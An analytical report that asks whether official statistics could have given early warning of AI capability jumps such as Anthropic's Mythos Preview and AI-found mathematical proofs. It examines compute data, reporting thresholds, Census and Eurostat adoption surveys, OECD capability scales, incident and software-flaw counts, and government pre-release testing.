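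Most chipmakers do not disclose exact sales, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes all its figures as estimates, often with significant uncertainty. The slowdown since 2024 may partly reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. But the fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth is too large to be just an effect of timing between two quarters.

Counting chips alone would understate the growth in computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the AI chips it makes for Google than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists that estimate under 4 November, five weeks after the quarter ended. No official AI statistic on compute is published nearly that quickly.

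Customs records are one underused source that governments hold. Epoch used them, together with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Customs offices collect these records continuously, so a statistics agency could probably turn them into a monthly series. The series would show which countries were adding capacity, but not which companies received the chips after they cleared customs.

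### What governments can see

The OECD measures compute by where people can rent it. In a 2023 pilot study, researchers counted 187 cloud regions, the areas where cloud companies group their data centres, across 39 economies. The OECD reports that only 13 of its member countries had public cloud chips suitable for training advanced models. This information is useful to a government deciding whether its universities need a national supercomputer.

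The OECD has since automated the count. Its software queries each cloud company's public system for the chips offered in each zone, a smaller unit than a region, and grades the zone by its best chip. The OECD still does not record how many chips a zone has, so a zone with a single Nvidia A100, a model from 2020, gets the same top grade as one with 100,000 of the newest chips. The count also leaves out private clusters and, so far, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent capacity to frontier developers. A company could therefore double its compute without changing the OECD's figures.

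Governments can collect data on training compute by requiring companies to report it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the US government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second.

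The cluster rule's threshold was well placed. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training, so 100,000 of them reach it. Epoch AI dates the first data centre of that size, xAI's Colossus 1, to 2 September 2024. Ten days later OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A statistician could easily have counted the data centre as a correct warning, although OpenAI's models had nothing to do with it.

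President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch estimates was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order covered planned training, so the government may have received some notice of Grok-3, but the reporting requirement ended just as models began to exceed the threshold. It probably would not have covered o1 anyway, since Epoch knew of no model above the threshold in 2024.

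The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if nobody has reported it.

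Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so a notice could arrive before the model is finished. No other measure of money or compute gives a government such an early signal about a particular model. The weakness of these notices is that nearly every frontier model triggers one.

### Would any of this have flagged Mythos Preview?

A rough calculation shows how low the thresholds had become. Epoch's median estimate is that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025. If the company trained with a quarter of them at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, it would perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second.

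| Amount of training compute | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 23 hours |
| Former US threshold | 10^26 | 10 days |
| Grok 4, which Epoch lists as the largest known run | 5 × 10^26 | 7 weeks |

Mythos Preview almost certainly exceeded the EU threshold, but any other model that Anthropic trained on that scale for more than a day would have exceeded it too. The former US threshold of 10^26 operations would soon have had the same problem. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In the signals approach, a notice sent for every model has a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.

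The EU duty also had legal gaps. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the international law firm CMS judged in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably rely on this exemption. The duties for models with systemic risk became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. In mid-April, after the announcement, a Commission spokesman said that officials were contacting Anthropic and had received "certain information", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

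A ranking of companies by compute would not have singled out Anthropic, which came third in Epoch's estimates for December 2025, behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These estimates appeared on 9 September 2026, five months after the announcement.

One compute figure did point towards Anthropic. In June 2025, ten months before Mythos Preview, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for the company became the largest AI data centre on record, with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. But the record has changed hands several times, with Microsoft and Meta also holding it, and its size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anyone who treated each new record as a warning would have raised many alarms. Anthropic has also not said where it trained Mythos Preview.

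Mythos's size may not explain its jump in capability. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) calls it Anthropic's largest model, whereas Anthropic credits its researchers' ideas. Both accounts may be right, since a new method can make it worthwhile to train a larger model.

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles in five months (5^0.43 = 2.0). If size alone explained the lead, the training run would have been about twice as large as expected, or somewhat larger if part of the usual progress comes from better methods.

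Outsiders could not have detected a difference that small. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Anthropic's total chip stock runs from 842,000 to 1,717,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of two, and nobody outside the company knew what share went into one model. Anthropic knew exactly how much computing power the model used, so a rule that compared each training run with the same company's previous largest could have used that figure. Such a rule would also have raised far fewer alarms than a fixed threshold. The Commission would then have known that an unusually large model was coming, but not that its largest gain would be in writing exploits.

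## Surveys of businesses and workers using AI

People and businesses adopt AI systems after their release, so figures on AI use give a late warning of new capabilities, but they can be published quickly. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks and publishes the results within days of the last reply, faster than any other official AI figure.

### A survey every two weeks

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees each year, leaving out farms, railways and a few other fields, and divides it into six panels. Every two weeks a different panel of 200,000 gets the questionnaire, so each firm is asked to respond once every twelve weeks. Answering is voluntary, and about 20,000 firms replied to each of the last four surveys of 2025, according to Allen's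 Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The Bureau adjusts the results for differences in response by state, industry and firm size.

Since September 2023, the questionnaire has included a question on whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks and another on whether it expects to use it in the next six months.

Simon Willison, a programmer who follows the releases, notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the figure for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 came out on 22 October. That delay was eighteen days, compared with twenty months or more for the patent counts in Stanford's index.

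The speed depends on the government staying open. During the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, the Bureau collected no responses for six weeks and published one finished survey six weeks late. It will not collect the missing responses later, so the series has a permanent gap.

### How the wording changes the answer

Until the shutdown, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully say no. When the survey resumed in November 2025, the Bureau asked about use "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms saying yes rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent in a few weeks. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the increase came from firms reporting uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had missed.

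Under the new wording, the share of U.S. firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37 percent. The national rate had reached 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to a table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

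The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. The Bureau then changed the wording again. From 19 October it asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, and gave new examples, such as forecasting and pricing. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name has had no obvious effect so far.

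Other surveys from late 2025 give very different rates for the same country. Allen compares three of them:

| Who answers | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census Bureau) | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | Share of the workforce using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | Share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI | 78% |
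| The same executives | Share of the workforce employed at firms that use language models | 54% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each survey weights large firms. Only 0.9 percent of American firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56 percent of the workforce. Suppose 60 percent of those large firms use AI and 20 percent of all others do. Counting each firm once gives an adoption rate of 20 percent, while weighting each firm by its number of employees gives 42 percent.

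Weighting explains less of the gap than this example suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, reports that weighting the Census results by employment raises the rate of AI use from 18 to 32 percent. That accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's survey of firms and the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. The mix of firms matters too. The economist John Haltiwanger, who advises the Bureau on measuring AI, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the Census data show rates of 50 to 70 percent for larger firms in the industries that use AI most.

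Executives may also overstate their firms' use of AI, since many are under pressure to show they have an AI strategy. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

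### Europe's annual surveys

Eurostat coordinates a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees. Firms see a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and report whether they use any of them for any purpose. The list probably helps respondents remember uses they would otherwise forget. Economists at the St. Louis Fed used the relation between narrow and broad use in Europe to project that 34 percent of American firms would report using AI for any purpose in early 2025. The Census Bureau's broader question found only half that share at the end of the year. Leaving out the smallest firms makes little difference, so the economists suspect that a general question with a few examples still misses much of firms' AI use.

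The latest EU-wide figure, which Eurostat released on 11 December 2025, is 20 percent for 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The rate was 7.7 percent in 2021, 8.1 percent in 2023 and 13.5 percent in 2024. Germany's statistics office, Destatis, has newer data. Its *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that 37 percent of German firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26 percent a year earlier.

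Both offices published their results before the survey year was over, which is quick for an annual statistic. But the results are a year apart. A government that followed only the German series would have had no new data for a year, during which Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and AI systems proved several famous conjectures.

Figures for Europe also differ. A Eurobarometer poll found that 42 percent of small and medium-sized EU companies use AI or "algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Algorithmic management includes software that draws up staff rotas, with or without AI.

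### Before the three events

In the winter before reasoning models arrived, the share of American firms using AI rose from 3.7 to 5.4 percent, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), an earlier Census paper. Allen's growth figures imply a rate of about 5.7 percent in September 2024, so adoption was growing very slowly by the time OpenAI released o1-preview. European statistics gave no warning either. Use there had barely changed between 2021 and 2023, and the jump to 13.5 percent became public only in January 2025, in Dell'Anna and Yilmaz's *AI on the rise among European businesses*.

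Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group found that the share of American firms expecting to use AI began to rise in August 2024, a month before o1-preview was released, while actual use stayed on its old trend until early 2025. But an analyst would have needed several surveys to distinguish the rise from noise, and by then the model was out. The Bureau had also replaced its entire sample on 12 August, which may account for part of the change. Even if the rise was real, firms were presumably planning to use products they had already seen, which did not include a reasoning model.

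The survey data were a worse guide before Mythos Preview. In September 2025, seven months before the announcement, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use by the largest companies fell from about 14 percent to 12 percent over the summer. Big businesses seemed to be losing interest in AI. Going by the Bureau's usual schedule, the latest published figure on 7 April 2026 was 18.9 percent, unchanged from late January.

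An automatic alarm that watched the series for unusual growth and ignored the notes would have mistaken the November 2025 change in wording for the fastest rise on record. Because Mythos Preview followed five months later, this false alarm could still have counted as a successful warning.

The rate of AI use did not change when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It was 19.8 percent both in the two weeks before the announcement and in the two weeks that included it. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public, and the partners with access had almost certainly been using AI already. A firm that switches from a weak model to a very strong one reports using AI both before and after the switch.

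Ordinary firms did start to adopt AI faster later that year. Averaging six surveys at a time covers all six panels and removes much of the noise:

| Twelve weeks ending | Average share of firms using AI | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 |

The faster growth was visible by the end of July, almost six weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof, so it could count as a true alarm under the signals approach. But most of the new users were businesses that had no part in building the system that found the proof, and they were probably responding to models already on sale. When jumps in capability come a few months apart, the adoption that follows one model overlaps with the period before the next, so a lagging indicator can be mistaken for a leading one.

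Eurostat's series has the same problem. If a rise of five points in a year counts as an alarm, the series missed reasoning models, gave a false alarm in January 2025, and gave a correct one in December 2025. But the correct alarm reflected what firms had bought by 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

Payment records show the order of events more clearly. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the share of businesses paying for AI jumped after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Haltiwanger describes a similar pattern in applications to start a business, where mentions of AI rose sharply in 2023.

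A better questionnaire would not solve this, because the firms that build frontier models have almost no effect on the result. OpenAI is one of about six million US firms with employees. If it were sampled and replied, its answer would be one of roughly 20,000, with about the same weight as a small accountancy practice's. It would also have reported using AI in September 2023 and in every survey since, so its answer would not have changed. Weighting by employment would barely help, since frontier developers employ a tiny share of the workforce. Even if one company's answers did show something remarkable, the Bureau could not publish them under its confidentiality rules.

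### Forecasting adoption

The question about future plans is the closest thing to a forecast in official AI statistics, and it has predicted adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months. About 7 percent were using it in the first quarter, and by the end of June use had risen to about 9 percent. A forecast of no change would have been about two points too low.

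Over a longer period, firms' plans have had a mixed record of predicting their AI use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' plans with their later use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption at first fell short of the plans, then briefly exceeded them, and has recently been close to them. In the third quarter of 2023, for instance, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's report on the paper.

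The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that predictions differed from actual use by less than two percentage points on average. Under the old wording, actual use rose by only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, so over six months a forecast of no change would often have been about as accurate.

Firms seem to have underestimated their future AI use again in 2026. Between December and May, the share expecting to use AI within six months never rose above 23 percent, but actual use passed that level in August. Firms' plans are a sensible guide for a ministry deciding how many training places to fund, as long as nothing important changes in the meantime, such as a jump in AI capability.

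### Knowing where a new capability will land

Adoption figures are more useful once a capability exists. When a developer improves a model, its existing customers can often use the new version the same day, so a government can use these figures to see where the effects will appear first. In spring 2026 about 40 percent of American firms in the information sector used AI, as did 34 percent in finance and insurance, but only about 14 percent in retail, so a fault in a widely used model would reach finance sooner than retail.

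The Census Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions to the survey. The second set, which went to all six panels between November 2025 and February 2026, covered how firms use AI. Of the firms that used AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. More than half used it in three functions or fewer. Only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. Repeating these questions would show a government whether firms were starting to depend on AI for work they could not quickly take back.

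Surveys of workers add detail that firms may not have. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. The share using it daily is the better guide to how many would struggle if the service failed.

Economists also estimate exposure to AI without surveying workers, by scoring how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared several of these scores with workers' reports of their own AI use. Individual scores accounted for between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers, for example, use AI less than the scores predict. A government that relied on the scores alone could send help to the wrong people.

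However, AI can put a firm at risk even if the firm doesn't use it. In the survey for early October 2026, 63 percent of health care and social assistance businesses said they had not used AI in the previous two weeks. A clinic that didn't use AI was no safer from an attacker with an AI-written exploit than one that used it every day. Its risk depended on how old its software was and how fast it could install security updates, and the Census Bureau's AI questions don't cover either of these.

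## Official scales of AI ability and counts of incidents

Surveys of AI use cannot distinguish a firm with a weak model from one with a strong model. The OECD has tried to rate the strength of AI directly with its AI Capability Indicators, released on 3 June 2025 as a beta version open to comment. The indicators are nine five-level scales, each comparing AI with one human ability, such as language or vision. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* describes the long-term goal as a PISA for AI, referring to the organisation's international tests of 15-year-olds.

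Public bodies also collect figures on harm that AI may have caused or made easier, including incidents reported in the news, data breaches and newly found software flaws. Ratings of ability and counts of harm are more closely related to dangerous capability than figures on patents, money or adoption.

### How experts place AI on a scale

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales with the OECD, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Level 1 describes what AI mastered long ago, and level 5 describes everything that people can do with the ability. Problem solving is the scale closest to the purpose of reasoning models. The OECD defines its levels roughly as follows:

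| Level | What an AI system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Solve problems stated in precise technical terms, such as equations or logical constraints; plan and schedule; make simple diagnoses from structured data |
| 2 | Combine calculation with reasoning about space and time to predict how a system may change, on problems stated in a field's usual terms |
| 3 | Turn a problem told in everyday words into a structured one and solve it; work out people's intentions; reason about ethical questions |
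| 4 | Identify and solve problems in a complex social setting; handle everyday common sense and some work in medicine, law or journalism; build rapport and learn from experience |
| 5 | Solve messy problems that cut across several fields; form long-term relationships; resolve conflicts and detect subtle issues such as bullying |

For each level of this scale, the experts identified five to ten AI benchmarks, human tests that researchers could adapt for AI, and example systems where any existed. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, every scale would ideally use tests that both people and machines can take, but many abilities have no such tests. Researchers have decades of benchmarks for language and vision but no formal assessments for creativity and social interaction. The experts fill the gaps with competitions, studies of individual systems and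 their own judgement.

The OECD rates AI on each scale at the highest level at which the best systems perform reliably. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires systems to meet "most aspects" of a level, but according to the chapter on method, a rated system can do everything up to that level. The difference affected the language rating. Language models failed part of level 3 because they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not keep learning after training, but the experts still put them at that level because they met most of the description.

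The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024:

| Level | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

The experts had therefore seen o1-preview, the first reasoning model. They judged it, like earlier language models, too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. OpenAI released the full o1 model a few weeks after the cut-off, and the OECD left later reasoning models such as o3 for the next edition.

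### Jumps the scales would miss

The level 2 rating in problem solving is based on older programs that follow explicit logical rules, such as logistics planners, which outperform people at narrow tasks. The OECD put language models at level 1 because they made up facts and failed on unfamiliar problems. Language models could therefore have gained a whole level in 2025 without changing the official rating.

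The creativity scale has the same problem. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, reached level 3 by finding strategies that surprised people, while the OECD considered language models typical of level 2. Separate ratings for language models would solve this, and the experts have already made most of the judgements needed.

The order of the levels is harder to fix. The upper levels of the problem-solving scale require common sense and social skill more than technical ability. Mathematicians state the Navier–Stokes problem in equations, the form that problems take at level 1. The AI agents that solved it in September 2026 did something far harder than any level 1 test, but their proof is no evidence that they can build rapport or detect bullying. A model that writes exploits could also stay at level 3 for years.

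This order makes sense for the OECD, whose education and skills staff want to know which human abilities machines can replace, because most jobs involve other people. But none of the nine scales measures skill at breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, computer programming is a typical task for level 3, which AI had already reached in 2024.

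### How much progress makes a level

The OECD has published a rough conversion between its levels and METR's time horizons. Its February 2026 working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describes four scenarios. For each, it gives hypothetical levels on all nine scales and the length of software task that AI would succeed at half the time by mid-2030. The starting point was a task length of 137 minutes.

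| Scenario | Software task length in 2030 | Language | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | 24 days | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the first scenario the task length doubles and no rating changes. In the second it grows about 21-fold, if a day means 24 hours, as the paper's growth rates imply. Problem solving then rises by one level. A 21-fold increase is 4.4 doublings:

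log₂(2,880 minutes ÷ 137 minutes) = 4.4

METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, and at that pace one OECD level takes about 19 months. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, which is 1.2 doublings, or roughly a quarter of a level. This conversion is crude because the OECD meant the levels as illustrations, but it suggests that a jump of that size would usually leave the ratings unchanged. A small gain could still move a system up a level, but the new rating would show little about the size of the gain.

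The scenarios give little warning, because the paper treats all four as plausible and assigns no probabilities. Some variants include superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks. The experts the OECD consulted mostly expected an outcome between slower and continued progress, but with low confidence. A minister could use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in very different futures, but not to decide when to act.

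The "progress stalls" scenario was out of date before the paper appeared. It allows for four hours in 2030, but METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already 320 minutes, although the estimate had a wide interval. The paper used information up to October 2025 and started from 137 minutes, although it also reported 217 minutes for GPT-5. It also used the November 2024 ratings as its baseline for 2025. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the old ratings influenced a wider assessment of risk.

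### Waiting for the second edition

The OECD took about six months to publish the first ratings. It planned an update for the beginning of 2026, and *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice from the OECD team on the European Commission's Futurium website, listed keeping the indicators up to date as a priority for that year. The OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no revised ratings in June 2026. In July the OECD still described the indicators as a beta, and it seems to have published no revision by early December.

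The newest official ratings were more than sixteen months old when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and more than twenty-one months old by the time of the first of the mathematical proofs. Even a prompt update in early 2026 would have covered only models that came before Mythos Preview.

The OECD had other plans that would suit early warning better. A monthly survey, due to start in 2026, would ask experts about abilities that public benchmarks do not cover. Expert groups would also study research plans and identify which missing abilities might be close to a breakthrough. The OECD planned to start developing new tests for the upper levels in 2027. The monthly survey could detect a change long before the next set of ratings, but the experts would need to know about unreleased models, and companies do not have to tell them.

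The OECD has used the scales to study jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), published on 26 May, compares the abilities each occupation requires with those of current AI and adds up the differences in a "capability gap" index. It covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). AI was rated 3 in language and 2 in problem solving. In simplified form, a job that needs level 3 in language and level 4 in problem solving therefore has a gap of two levels, which would shrink to one if AI gained a level in problem solving.

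Office and administrative support has the smallest gap between what AI can do and what the work requires, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Jobs that depend on judgement, dealing with people or irregular physical work have larger gaps. The OECD does not present the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices. A ministry could use it to decide which workers to retrain first over the next five to ten years. "Current" AI probably means AI as of November 2024, because the OECD had published no newer ratings when it released the measure.

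### Stanford's yearly benchmark scores

The technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index reports test results without converting them into levels, so it can show gains too small to change a level. The 2026 edition showed clearly that AI progress had not stalled. Success on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, rose from 12 to about 66 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the best models went from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent of the human baseline in one year.

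The figures also show that AI ability is uneven. A Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1 percent of the time. Robots scored 89.4 percent on a set of simulated tasks but succeeded at only 12 percent of household tasks. A single level for "vision" or "manipulation" does not show these large differences.

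However, the 2026 edition appeared just after the Mythos announcement, and in it the co-chairs wrote that leading models were "now nearly indistinguishable from one another". That was a fair description of the models on sale, but it left out Mythos Preview. The next regular edition would be due about a year after the announcement.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified are also near the maximum, which leaves little room to show another jump. Stanford warns that benchmarks are saturating and that independent tests do not always confirm developers' results. The Index is more useful as a record of the past year and a guide to which tests need replacing than as a warning of future jumps.

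### Counting AI incidents in the news

Incident counts track harm rather than ability. Stanford HAI reports 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which is based on news reports, also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, the number of incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025.

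At 324 a month, the OECD's total would be almost 3,900 a year, more than ten times Stanford's. Part of the difference is probably that the OECD includes hazards. The growth rates are much closer, at 55 percent in a year for Stanford and an average of 52 percent a year for the OECD. An official should therefore pay more attention to changes in a series than to its level.

Even the growth in incident counts may have little to do with more capable models. The share of EU firms using AI grew by about 57 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. If incidents rise in proportion to use, the counts would have grown at roughly this rate even if no system had become more dangerous. Dividing incidents by a measure of use would help, but the result would be no more reliable than the usage data.

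News coverage also distorts incident counts. Editors run more AI stories when readers are interested in AI, and a lawsuit or a famous victim can bring many old cases to light. Editors may stop covering minor incidents once they are common, so the count could fall while harm increases. Journalists never hear about many serious incidents, especially when the victim is a company that would rather keep quiet.

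Each of the three jumps could have happened without causing an immediate incident. The announcement of Mythos Preview might qualify as a hazard, but it would add only one entry to several hundred that month, and officials who follow the news would already have known about it.

### Software flaws and the effort spent finding them

Cybersecurity has better records. Companies and researchers register newly found software flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and the worst are rated "high" or "critical". Epoch AI counted these serious flaws at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

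Epoch published the figures on 11 June, eleven days after the end of May, which is faster even than the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. The true rise was probably larger, because a flaw can take time to enter the catalogue after somebody finds it. But the rise began when the organisations received the model, so it could confirm the jump in capability and could not have warned of it.

It is also uncertain what kind of jump the count confirms. The number of flaws depends on two things:

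flaws found = effort spent searching × flaws found per unit of effort

The organisations might have produced the same rise by searching 3.6 times as hard in May with no better tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to use its models for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the spending. A bigger catch of fish can similarly mean more fish or more boats, so fisheries scientists divide the catch by the fishing effort, such as days at sea. The equivalent for software would be serious flaws found per dollar or per hour of computing.

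Some partners' reports suggest that the search did become more productive. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Its comment covered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Mythos Preview. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new classes of flaw.

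A high count of flaws is partly good news, since owners can repair a flaw once they know about it. The count would therefore look alarming even in a month when defenders did unusually well. To tell whether a high count meant danger, officials would also need to know how many of the flaws attackers had used and how quickly owners had fixed them.

### When breach reports rise

Data breaches are closer to actual harm. According to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was about eight times as high. AI is a suspected factor in many of the cases.

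Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain a rise of that size. If the true number of breaches had stayed the same, victims would have reported at most one in eight during the spring, even if they reported every breach in October. One attack can also produce several reports. If an intruder breaks into a supplier that stores data for 200 firms, all 200 may file a report. A regulator could correct for this by counting attacks and victims separately.

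Dates and causes are harder to establish. A firm may report a breach weeks after the intruder got in, so a high count in October can partly reflect attacks from September. A report also rarely shows whether the attacker used AI, because the victim sees the damage but not the attacker's tools. New laws that require firms to report can also raise the count suddenly, much as the Census Bureau's new wording raised the rate of AI use.

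The Japanese figures provided evidence of the April jump in exploit writing six months late. But a figure published after a jump in capability can still appear before the harm that follows. In June Epoch AI warned that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, software owners would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. An official who read the count of serious flaws on 11 June had almost sixteen weeks before the start of October, enough time to press hospitals and power companies to install updates.

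One such sequence does not show that the attackers in Japan used the same flaws, or models as strong as Mythos Preview. The stronger reason to watch these counts is that organisations around the world run the same software, so a method that works in Japan will often work in Germany. If regulators published weekly breach reports, broken down by the software involved, a rise in one country could give others days or weeks to prepare. A single total for all breaches would be much less useful.

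For biological weapons, waiting for incidents would be a poor strategy, because the first one could be a catastrophe. A record with no attacks is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks occurred independently at an average rate of one a year. The chance of seeing none in three years would be:

e^(−3) = 5 percent

Three years without an attack are therefore only just consistent, by the usual 95 percent standard, with a rate of almost one attack a year. A government that wants to learn sooner whether a model could help someone make such a weapon has to test the model itself.

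## Government tests of models before release

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Their results come closer than any other official data to measuring dangerous capability, although neither body is a statistics office.

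### How the institutes obtain models

Developers provide their models under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them.

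The companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. The public versions refuse many dangerous requests, so testing them would partly measure how well the refusals work. Someone who steals a model, or finds a way around its refusals, can use the capabilities that the refusals were blocking.

By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. The public cannot tell from the number of evaluations how capable the models were, but CAISI does publish some results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts how often the Chinese model Kimi K3 and other models succeed on ExploitBench, with error bars.

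President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gives this testing more structure. It provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers that join the scheme give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. The order creates no licence or permit, according to the legal summary *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

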